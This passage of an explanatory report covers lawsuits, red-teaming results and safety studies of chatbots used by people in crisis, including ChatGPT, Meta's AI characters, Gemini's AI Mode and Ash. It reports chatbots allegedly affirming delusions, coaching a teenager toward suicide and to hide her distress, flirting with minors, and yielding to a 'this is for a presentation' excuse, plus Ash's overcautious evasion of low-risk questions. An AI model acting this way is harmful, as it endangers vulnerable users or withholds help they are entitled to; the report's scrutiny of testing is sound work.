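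In some cases the alleged victims never used the chatbot. In December 2025 the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Police said her son had killed her and then himself, and the heirs allege that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. OpenAI later tried to stop a related federal suit by arguing that it was too similar to a case in state court, but a federal judge rejected that argument, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling allowed both cases to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

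The largest group of suits follows a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Families of seven people killed or injured sued in April, alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police about the suspected attacker. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were present at the shooting filed further complaints on 2 September. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its staff reviewed conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. The suits therefore concern how the company acted on warning signs after release more than how the model performed in tests before release.

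OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss another lawsuit over a shooting, the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. One is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. He told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. He also said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter looking for explicit statements of suicidal intent would probably have ignored both words. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

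OpenAI asked the public in February 2026 to reserve judgement on the coordinated cases, because initial court filings often leave out relevant facts. That is reasonable while most of the chat histories remain private, but the same caution applies to the excerpts OpenAI chooses for its defence.

### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI. The state is suing for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the state wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

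On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). A subpoena is part of an investigation and is not an accusation that the company broke the law. OpenAI told Fortune that it would respond "constructively".

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They use the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. They claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This may be easier to prove than a family's wrongful death claim, since a state can generally show that a company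 deceived consumers without proving that its product caused a particular death. The states would still have to show what OpenAI told the public about its tests and why it was misleading.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models follow human values.

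OpenAI points to its parental controls and break reminders, and says that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. The states' allegations may all predate that version. The campaign group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new safeguards don't work as intended. As of mid-October, nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

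### Which failures OpenAI could have tested for

OpenAI had tests for explicit suicidal intent and for requests for instructions. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 13% to 20% of the test cases, though they were deliberately hard. For this kind of failure, the main question is what score a company should require before release. OpenAI also had a human warning about the April update, but no rule requiring it to act on one.

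OpenAI could easily have tested the update for sycophancy. Its published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company had been discussing the problem. Testers could have given the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same 200 messages from users with bad plans, such as stopping a prescribed medicine or cutting off a concerned sister, and counted how often each version approved. A sharp rise from the old version to the new one would have been reason enough to delay the update, even if testers had not agreed on an ideal approval rate.

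OpenAI could also have tested how the model responded to delusions and how it behaved in long conversations. A psychiatrist can write a message from someone who believes that aircraft are controlling his thoughts, and a model that handles only 27% of difficult cases well would soon fail. Long conversations cost more to run and grade, but simulated users can produce them, and OpenAI could have drawn on real examples from the nearly three years since ChatGPT's launch. By 2025, the company knew that people were confiding in ChatGPT and that GPT-4o could be sycophantic, though it could fairly say that it can't foresee every fault.

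Some effects would have been very hard to see before release. If 10,000 people had tried the April update for a week, about seven would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, by OpenAI's later estimate. Their reactions would have barely changed the overall results, and some of the seven might have given a thumbs-up to replies that fed their delusions. A short trial also could not have shown how months of such replies affect a person.

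OpenAI could still have looked for these effects after releasing the update. In October 2025, it estimated how often ChatGPT responded badly in real conversations about suicide, delusions and emotional reliance, before and after a change. The same comparison over the last weekend of April could have shown whether the sycophantic version responded worse to people in crisis.

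## Meta's AI characters and Google's Gemini: chatbots opened to minors

OpenAI missed its model's sycophancy partly because it had no release test for sycophancy. Meta did test a chatbot on suicide and self-harm in 2025, and the chatbot failed more than half the time. Meta says it never launched that product, but teenagers could already use its other chatbots. The parents of a 13-year-old girl are suing Google, alleging that she planned her suicide with the help of Gemini, Google's AI model. Her school had blocked the Gemini app, but she reached the model through Google's search engine.

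### Meta's rules for acceptable replies

Meta runs a general assistant, Meta AI, and chatbots with invented personalities, which it calls AI characters. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Reuters, as quoted in Willison (2025), the document ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots.

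The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that one reply listed as acceptable called a child's body "a work of art". The rules also let chatbots generate false medical information. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

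Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. It later called their inclusion an error, according to a letter from Senator Ed Markey, who again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots. "Acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek. The rules therefore set a minimum standard and don't show how often a chatbot flirted with a child.

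These rules still matter for predeployment testing, because a tester needs a standard to grade against. A tester who posed as a 13-year-old and received a romantic reply would have had to pass it, and more tests would have given the same result. Only someone who questioned the rules could have found the fault, and the people responsible for questioning them had approved them.

### The red-teaming results

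New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the safety of children on its platforms, and a jury began hearing the case in February 2026. One of the witnesses was Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University. He cited an internal red-teaming report, dated 6 June 2025, with these failure rates:

| Subject of the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
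| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* counted a failure when the chatbot broke Meta's own content policies. The chatbot failed more than half of the tests about suicide, but these were red-teaming tests with deliberately hard prompts, so the rate does not show how often ordinary conversations about suicide went wrong. Even so, a chatbot that fails this often on hard prompts is not ready for teenagers.

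The chatbots may have done worse with children than the test results showed. Meta ran the test about two months before it deleted the passages on romance with minors from its rules. If the red-teamers graded replies against the earlier rules, they may have counted some romantic replies to children as passes.

Meta answered that it had halted the product's release because of the results. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports McCoy's testimony that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. Both accounts may be right, since Meta could have tested and shelved one product while releasing others with less scrutiny.

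### What teenagers could already use

In the summer of 2025, users as young as 13 could use Meta AI in a separate app and inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Common Sense Media (2025) published a test of it on 28 August, less than three months after the date of the red-teaming report. The test found that Meta's chatbots encouraged self-harm, ignored requests for support and pretended to be real people. Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

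These findings concern a product on the market, so shelving another chatbot did not protect the teenagers using this one. But Common Sense Media and Meta used different tests, so the findings can't show whether Meta AI would also have failed 54.8% of the suicide prompts. The two chatbots may have shared a model and filters, or had little in common.

New Mexico won its case against Meta. The jury trial ended on 25 March 2026, according to Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the case, says that after a second phase the state obtained a judgment of $942 million in penalties and money to repair the harm, along with five years of supervised reform. Meta had denied the allegations.

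The state's main claims concerned Meta's social media platforms, including algorithms that steered children towards harmful material, so the judgment is not a ruling that a Meta chatbot injured anyone. The state also accused Meta of telling the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. A lawyer could similarly use a failed chatbot test as evidence that a company had been warned.

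### Gemini on a school laptop

In May 2025, Google announced a version of Gemini for children under 13, and a coalition of child safety groups urged it to stop, according to EPIC's *Advocates and child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI chatbot* (2025). In September, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both this version and the one for teenagers "High Risk". Both appeared to be the adult Gemini with extra safety features. Common Sense Media found that the teenage version gave 13-year-olds the same answers as 17-year-olds and regularly missed signs of mental illness, especially in longer conversations.

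The girl in the North Carolina case, whom her lawyers call Emma, used neither version. She was in seventh grade in Charlotte, and her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT. But BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that she could still use Google Search on her Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. Search included AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature that runs on Gemini. According to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), school administrators have complained that Google's system did not let them switch off AI Mode.

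Emma's lawyers allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that AI Mode first appeared in response to an ordinary search, and that she began using it heavily in December 2025. They say she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026, and that she became convinced she had several serious psychological disorders and that suicide was her only way out. They allege that Gemini coached her to hide her distress from her family and suggested songs and quotations for her funeral. They also say she asked it at one point how to stop her "addiction" to asking AI questions.

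On 17 March the school's monitoring software, made by another company, flagged a document titled "Funeral". Emma had started it more than a month earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). Her lawyers say the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months before, and that this former counsellor warned Emma's parents. Her mother logged into the school account and watched Emma writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. Emma survived and now has weekly therapy.

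Her parents sued in a California state court on 2 November 2026. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case then moved to federal court. The parents claim that Gemini's design was defective and that Google was negligent, failed to warn users and broke California's new law on companion chatbots. Google says it is reviewing the claims and takes them very seriously. It also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them.

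The allegations have not been tested in court, and Emma's lawyers chose which messages to quote. According to the complaint, she had no history of mental illness, but mental illness often begins in adolescence, so her heavy use of the chatbot may have been partly a symptom.

Testing what Emma could reach would have been simple. A tester could have signed in to a student account with the Gemini app blocked, made an ordinary search, opened AI Mode and typed "I am planning my own funeral", a message Emma allegedly sent. Opening AI Mode would have shown that blocking the app did not keep students away from the model, and the reply would have shown whether the safeguards worked. It is harder to test for what happened over the months in which Emma diagnosed herself, because a reply that discusses the symptoms of depression can be sensible on its own. That would take long conversations with simulated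 teenagers.

### Schools that cannot refuse

Schools deploy Gemini, but Google decides which features they can turn off. In August 2026 Google turned on Gemini in Google Classroom, its software for assignments and lessons, for many younger students. It had previously been on by default only for those aged 18 and over. According to Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, the change applied to schools that had already allowed the Gemini app or a related product. Several administrators learned of the change only afterwards. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that schools had little time to decide how to respond.

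The week Emma's parents sued, Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools and its search engine by default for school pupils. But a school that turns Search back on must also accept AI features. A Google executive said the company could not offer search without AI because the two are "deeply integrated".

Parents filed a class action in Texas on 1 December, asking the court to order Google to disable AI in its education products. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) gives the lawyers' account. The parents would also accept an order letting schools and parents decide, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). Google did not immediately comment on the suit, but has said it works with educators to build AI that deepens learning and keeps children safe. Also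 on 1 December, dozens of lawmakers asked two federal agencies to investigate.

### The Gavalas suit

Google was already defending a case about an adult, filed on 4 March 2026 by Joel Gavalas over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes it as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping and travel plans. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports his father's allegation that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was a conscious being he had to free from captivity. Gavalas allegedly prepared for violence near Miami's airport at Gemini's urging, and died by suicide on 2 October. His father blames Gemini's design, which he says treats a user's distress as an opportunity for storytelling.

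Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Google's defence has the same weakness as the similar one OpenAI used in the Raine case.

Gavalas's father also alleges that his son's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags and that Google did not intervene, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). Yet Angelo quotes the lawsuit as claiming that "no self-harm detection was triggered". The two claims are consistent only if the flags recorded messages without starting any safety procedure. If so, the system would have scored well on a test that checked only whether it recognised danger. Google had not formally answered the suit by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

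### Good and bad scores for the same name

Google also defended itself by citing an outside evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test. This was probably CARE, which tests how models reply to people in crisis. Gemini 3 was the first major model to score 100% on CARE, according to Koetsier's *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test*.

The result is weak evidence about Jonathan Gavalas's case. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, after his death, so he used an earlier model. In addition, CARE consists of five single-message scenarios, whereas he talked to Gemini for about two months.

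It doesn't cover Emma's case either. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* gives results for 50 replies per model. Gemini 3 Pro had no critical failures, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 20% of the time. So did Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model that Google released in the month Emma's heavy use began. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, 50 replies without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

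Emma's parents rely on a different test, by a research group called KORA. According to Bot Mutiny, they allege that in this test Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. KORA's own summary, *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (korabench), confirms that Gemini 3 models scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

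KORA's researchers also retested each model after telling it that the user was a child of a particular age, and every model improved, by an average of 26 points. Google knows which accounts belong to schoolchildren, so it may have had an easy way to make Gemini's replies safer. Emma's lawyers do not say whether AI Mode received her age, and a model with Google's search instructions and filters may behave differently from the one KORA tested.

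Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested AI Mode itself, so its results are the closest evidence about what Emma used, though its testers may have used a different version. Torney, who leads the institute's assessments, writes that Google's AI search features failed in all five categories of severe harm it tested, including missed suicide risk. The institute gave those features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and rated the separate Gemini app for schools "High Risk".

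### What a company's failed test proves

Meta's failure rate can be used to argue either that the company is guilty or that its testing worked. Meta says its red-teamers found a dangerous chatbot before the public could use it, and the company stopped it. If so, treating their report as evidence of guilt could make children less safe, because companies would run fewer tests or avoid writing down the results.

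A plaintiff could argue instead that by June 2025 Meta knew its technology often mishandled suicide. If the chatbots teenagers used had the same faults, Meta had a reason to fix them, restrict them or warn parents, and it needed to be careful about what it told the public.

Both arguments can be right, because Meta could have made a good decision about the new product and still ignored what the results implied for the old ones. Four kinds of internal document would help settle this.

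| Document | Supports Meta if | Supports a plaintiff if |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tested chatbot | Its model or filters differed from those in use | Teenagers were using the same ones |
| Record of the launch decision | Managers cancelled the product because of the test | They had another reason, or released it later under another name |
| Test results for the chatbots in use | They were much better | They were similar |
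| Record of later changes | Engineers fixed the chatbots in use and tested them again | Nobody acted on the results |

The third row probably matters most. If the chatbot in use failed on 5% of the same prompts, Meta had kept the worse product away from children. If it failed on 50%, Meta had withheld one dangerous chatbot while leaving another available. Meta may also have had no results for the chatbot in use, which would suggest carelessness more than knowledge of the danger.

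The dispute with Google depends on similar records. Emma's parents allege that Google's executives knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous and rushed it out anyway. KORA's results can't prove this, because outside researchers normally test a model only after its release. The parents would need Google's own test results from before December 2025, and records of who approved the model for student accounts and what those people had read. If Google never tested AI Mode with student accounts, the parents would find it harder to show that executives knew of the danger, but easier to argue that the company was negligent.

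## Koko, Woebot, Yara AI and Ash: services withdrawn by their own makers

The makers of Koko, Woebot, Yara AI and Ash withdrew services that people were already using, whereas Meta says it stopped a chatbot before launch because of bad test results. No court ordered the four withdrawals. Koko's co-founder found machine-written sympathy sterile, while Woebot's founder blamed the cost of regulation. Yara's founder decided that AI was dangerous for people in crisis. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, said it had no clear legal way to operate in the United Kingdom. Outsiders dispute some of the makers' explanations. Woebot and Ash had more published evidence of benefit than the general-purpose assistants their users could turn to instead, so withdrawing them may not have made people safer.

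### Koko: sympathy drafted by GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit service where people post about a problem and other users reply. In a short trial, it used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft replies for these helpers. According to Gizmodo, helpers could edit, send or reject each draft.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the trial's results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. The trial involved about 30,000 messages and 4,000 people, according to *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* (Morris, 2023). Recipients rated messages written with GPT-3 significantly higher than messages that people wrote alone (*p* < .001), and response times halved to well under a minute.

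These results are weaker than they sound. The *p*-value means that the difference in ratings was probably not due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. If Koko compared 30,000 AI-assisted messages with as many human ones, a difference of three hundredths of a standard deviation would pass that threshold, and no recipient would notice it. Helpers could also reject bad drafts, so the ratings cover only messages that a person had approved. Like a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, a high rating shows that someone liked a reply, not that it helped.

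Having a person approve each draft was a safeguard that Tessa and Character.AI lacked. But the helpers were other users, not clinicians, and a reply sent in under a minute leaves little time to read the draft carefully.

Morris told Gizmodo that Koko ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". He had written on Twitter that "it didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, which made it sound as if recipients had not known at first. Academics, journalists and technologists accused him of tricking vulnerable people into becoming test subjects, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

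Morris called this a misunderstanding. According to Gizmodo Australia, he said that Koko had explained the bot when people signed up, and that each assisted reply carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The label did not explain what the bot had done. Morris later said that users had consented, but that their consent was unnecessary because they had accepted the standard user agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023).

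Users could have seen the label without realising that a language model had written most of a message. Accepting a service's terms also differs from informed consent, in which researchers explain an experiment and its risks before people agree to take part. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said the trial was "highly unethical" if users had not consented, and that experiments on people with mental health problems need independent review.

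An ethics committee would probably have asked Koko for a clearer explanation. Koko could also have shown the label to a dozen users before the trial and asked them who they thought had written the message.

### Woebot: a scripted chatbot and the cost of clearance

Woebot was a scripted chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and its maker, Woebot Health, retired the app on 30 June 2025. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company emailed users about two months beforehand. Users could download their conversations until the last day, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July. Luka had given Replika's users no such notice before it removed erotic role-play.

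Woebot had been studied more than most mental health apps. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile published a randomised trial of it in 2017 with young adults who had symptoms of depression and anxiety. According to DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*, the company also claimed that users formed a bond with Woebot comparable to a patient's bond with a therapist. Feeling such a bond doesn't show that users recovered.

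In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to a Woebot product for postpartum depression. This status can speed up a review but is not an approval. According to the DiMe case study, the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's versions for adults, adolescents and mothers.

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). The company faced this problem before it tried to add generative AI. A generative version raised another, because the FDA had issued no guidance on how developers should test products built on language models. Darcy argued in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than the agency could regulate it.

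Woebot Health had already started gathering evidence. Its own staff reported an exploratory randomised trial of a generative version in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues). But the company couldn't know what further evidence the FDA would want. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and found that it still included no generative product for a mental health condition.

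Darcy's account is a better explanation of why Woebot did not become an authorised treatment than of why the existing app had to close, because the app had already operated for eight years without FDA clearance. Refractor's *Therapy shock* cites industry experts who thought the practical challenges of delivering such a service were the most likely reason for the closure. Keeping the old chatbot running cost money, and the company probably saw no affordable way to turn it into either an authorised treatment or a generative product that could compete with ChatGPT.

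Darcy kept the company open, and nine people stayed to build a new product, this one designed to avoid the FDA's jurisdiction. If her account is right, the rules led a company that had run clinical trials to work on a product the FDA would not examine.

### Yara AI: a founder who called his product dangerous

Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, and Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist, launched Yara AI in 2024 and described it as a clinically inspired therapy platform. It had a few thousand users at most when they closed it in November 2025.

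Explaining the decision on LinkedIn, Braidwood wrote that when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out, AI becomes "Dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous." (Behavioral Health Business, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, 2025). He told a commenter that the risks had kept him up all night (Lazzaro, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, 2025).

His main technical objection was that language models are poor at detecting how a person changes over time. A user might mention on Monday that she has stopped going to choir, on Thursday that she is ignoring her friends' calls, and a week later that she has missed three days of work. A chatbot could reply sensibly to each message and still miss that she was getting worse, which a good therapist would notice. Testing each conversation separately would not reveal this failure. OpenAI's "safety summaries",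 announced six months after Yara closed, address the same weakness by carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next.

According to Failory, Yara's founders built it for low-risk users who wanted to reflect and grow, but people in crisis used it too. To address this, the team developed a system for switching the chatbot between modes. When the team closed the app, it released this and other safety software for anyone to use.

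Even so, Braidwood based his case more on his judgment than on measured results. Failory describes him as reacting to what could go wrong rather than to something that already had. The safety software may help other developers, but it can't show how often Yara failed with real users.

Braidwood also had commercial reasons to close. AllMind's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* reports that Yara had less than $1 million in funding, and that the founders hesitated to raise more and cancelled a planned subscription. They worried about liability and new laws, including a ban on AI therapy in Illinois. A founder in that position may prefer to describe the closure as a matter of conscience, though here the financial and safety reasons overlap, because a single lawsuit over a death could ruin a company of that size.

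### Ash leaves the United Kingdom

Unlike Braidwood, the New York company Slingshot AI thinks a chatbot trained specifically for mental health can be safer than the general-purpose assistants people already use. Its chatbot, Ash, runs on a language model that Slingshot trained further on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts related to mental health.

Slingshot launched Ash in the UK in July 2025 and withdrew it in January 2026. The company told users it was concerned about breaking the rules, according to Aguilar (2026) in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*. Its chief executive wrote that there was no "clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". Megan Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health, says Slingshot had spent months talking to regulators, and attributes the withdrawal to "regulatory ambiguity" rather than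 a safety failure.

Aguilar wrote that Americans debate which mental health apps count as medical devices, but that the UK leaves "little wiggle room" for products that claim exemption as wellness tools. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), does not appear to have said publicly whether it considered Ash a medical device.

### How a "wellbeing" label meets device law

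The answer depends on whether Ash has a medical purpose. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, says a product with no medical purpose, such as a purely cosmetic one, is not a medical device. But a company can give an ordinary product a medical purpose through its advertising. According to the law firm CMS's *Wellness brands under scrutiny*, medical claims can be enough to make a product a device, and the company then can't lawfully sell it in Great Britain without the required authorisation or conformity marking.

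Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes an advertisement for a hooded jumper with stress balls in its sleeves. The advertisement promised "Say Goodbye ADHD, anxiety and racing thoughts", and the ASA ruled that the company would have to register the jumper as a medical device to make such claims. By the same logic, calling a chatbot a wellbeing app does little to keep it from being treated as a medical device if the rest of its marketing promises to relieve anxiety.

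Slingshot AI has described Ash both as therapy and as a wellbeing app. In an app store listing from June 2025, the company called it "Ash - AI Therapy" and "the first AI designed for therapy". In slides for the FDA, it called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" that "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders". A later listing used the name "Ash - AI for Mental Health" and included the claim that 91% of regular users had met or made progress towards their goals. British users may have seen different wording, but a regulator who read the word "therapy" would have had good reason to ask whether Ash was meant as a treatment.

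Research can create the same problem. Slingshot studied people with at least moderate depression or anxiety and reported that their symptoms fell. Using that result to attract customers would come close to claiming that Ash treats depression. A competitor that had never measured depression would have less to explain. The rules are meant to make companies prove their medical claims, but they can also discourage a wellbeing company from doing the research.

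Slingshot could have sought approval for Ash as a medical device. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026) describes a mental health chatbot with approval as a Class II medical device, seven peer-reviewed studies and more than 600,000 patients in the UK and the United States. But Limbic sells to health services and insurers, and Slingshot offered Ash directly to the public. The chief executive's complaint about the lack of a route applied to a product that Slingshot wanted to keep as a wellbeing app.

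The rules also affected larger companies. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on patients' records, would not be available in the UK until the company had done more compliance work (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*). People in the UK could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their depression.

### Slingshot's evidence that Ash works

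Two months before the withdrawal, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a pilot study of Ash, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*. The first version covered 305 people. A September 2026 revision follows 299 American adults for up to a year. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. The researchers nonetheless classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders.

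The study had no comparison group. People joined when their symptoms were at least moderate, and many would have improved without Ash. In the first version, 36.4% were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were also in therapy, according to *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, published in The Hemingway Report. *Reflections*, written by a consultant to Slingshot, concludes that the study can't show whether Ash caused the improvement. The figure of 0.93 also can't be compared with the 0.20 in Tessa's trial, because Tessa's researchers subtracted the change in people on the waiting list.

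The researchers included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who tried Ash, felt worse and left immediately would not appear in the results. Depression had worsened in five of the 217 people with results at six weeks.

Slingshot said Ash's safeguards worked every time. In a study of the chatbot, software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had responded correctly in all 76. But the researchers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance problems, who would have tested the safeguards hardest. In *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025), outside experts said the study was an important step but did not prove anything, and that the safety tests were less comprehensive than Slingshot suggested.

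Three of the study's five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds advisor shares, and the fifth received a research grant from the company.

### Slingshot's safety tests and audit

In January 2026, the month Ash left the UK, Slingshot published a larger safety study, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which it later revised. The researchers sent the same risky prompts to Ash and six general-purpose models and counted the harmful replies. They then repeated the prompts with an innocent excuse, "This is for a presentation".

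| Prompts about | Ash | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the excuse | 10.0% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| The same, with the excuse | 18.0% | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| The same, with the excuse | 8.8% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

Ash did best in every row of this table, although another model, DeepSeek V3, gave fewer harmful replies about substance use when there was no excuse. On suicide and self-harm, the excuse removed most of Ash's advantage. The researchers tested the models without the safeguards that companies add to their finished products, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5 did here.

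In another test, Ash was so cautious that it directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low risk, whereas GPT-5 answered all of them. An evasive reply is unlikely to give dangerous information, but it may be useless to someone who wants basic facts about suicide.

The researchers then audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury, of which Ash's safety classifier had already detected 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash had still given the user crisis information, because the conversational model detected the risk that the classifier had missed. Ash gave none in the other three, which all concerned self-injury. After one of those three conversations, the user wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone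 away.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those 800 conversations. Without them, the rate is at least 0.56%, which is still low. The classifier alone did much worse, missing at least 15% of the genuine cases that the language model had flagged.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases the language model had missed. Six involved suicide or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis information in all six. That is reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 40% in such conversations. Giving out a hotline number is also a modest standard, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case showed.

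The audit found problems that a test written without real conversations would probably miss. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages. Slingshot had trained its classifier on real conversations for this reason, but a company can collect those only after people have started using the chatbot.

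The audit also supports Braidwood on one point. Slingshot tells users that Ash isn't built for crises, yet 1% of the random sample involved suicide or self-injury. The maker of such a chatbot has to prepare for people in crisis even if it gives users this warning.

### A bot that never reached its users

The Vitiligo Research Foundation, a nonprofit focused on a condition in which the skin loses pigment, paused a therapy bot before launch. Futurism reports that the foundation had read about "AI psychosis", an informal name for paranoid delusions and other symptoms that seem to follow heavy chatbot use. It cited an OpenAI investor who had started posting conspiracy theories after long conversations with ChatGPT.

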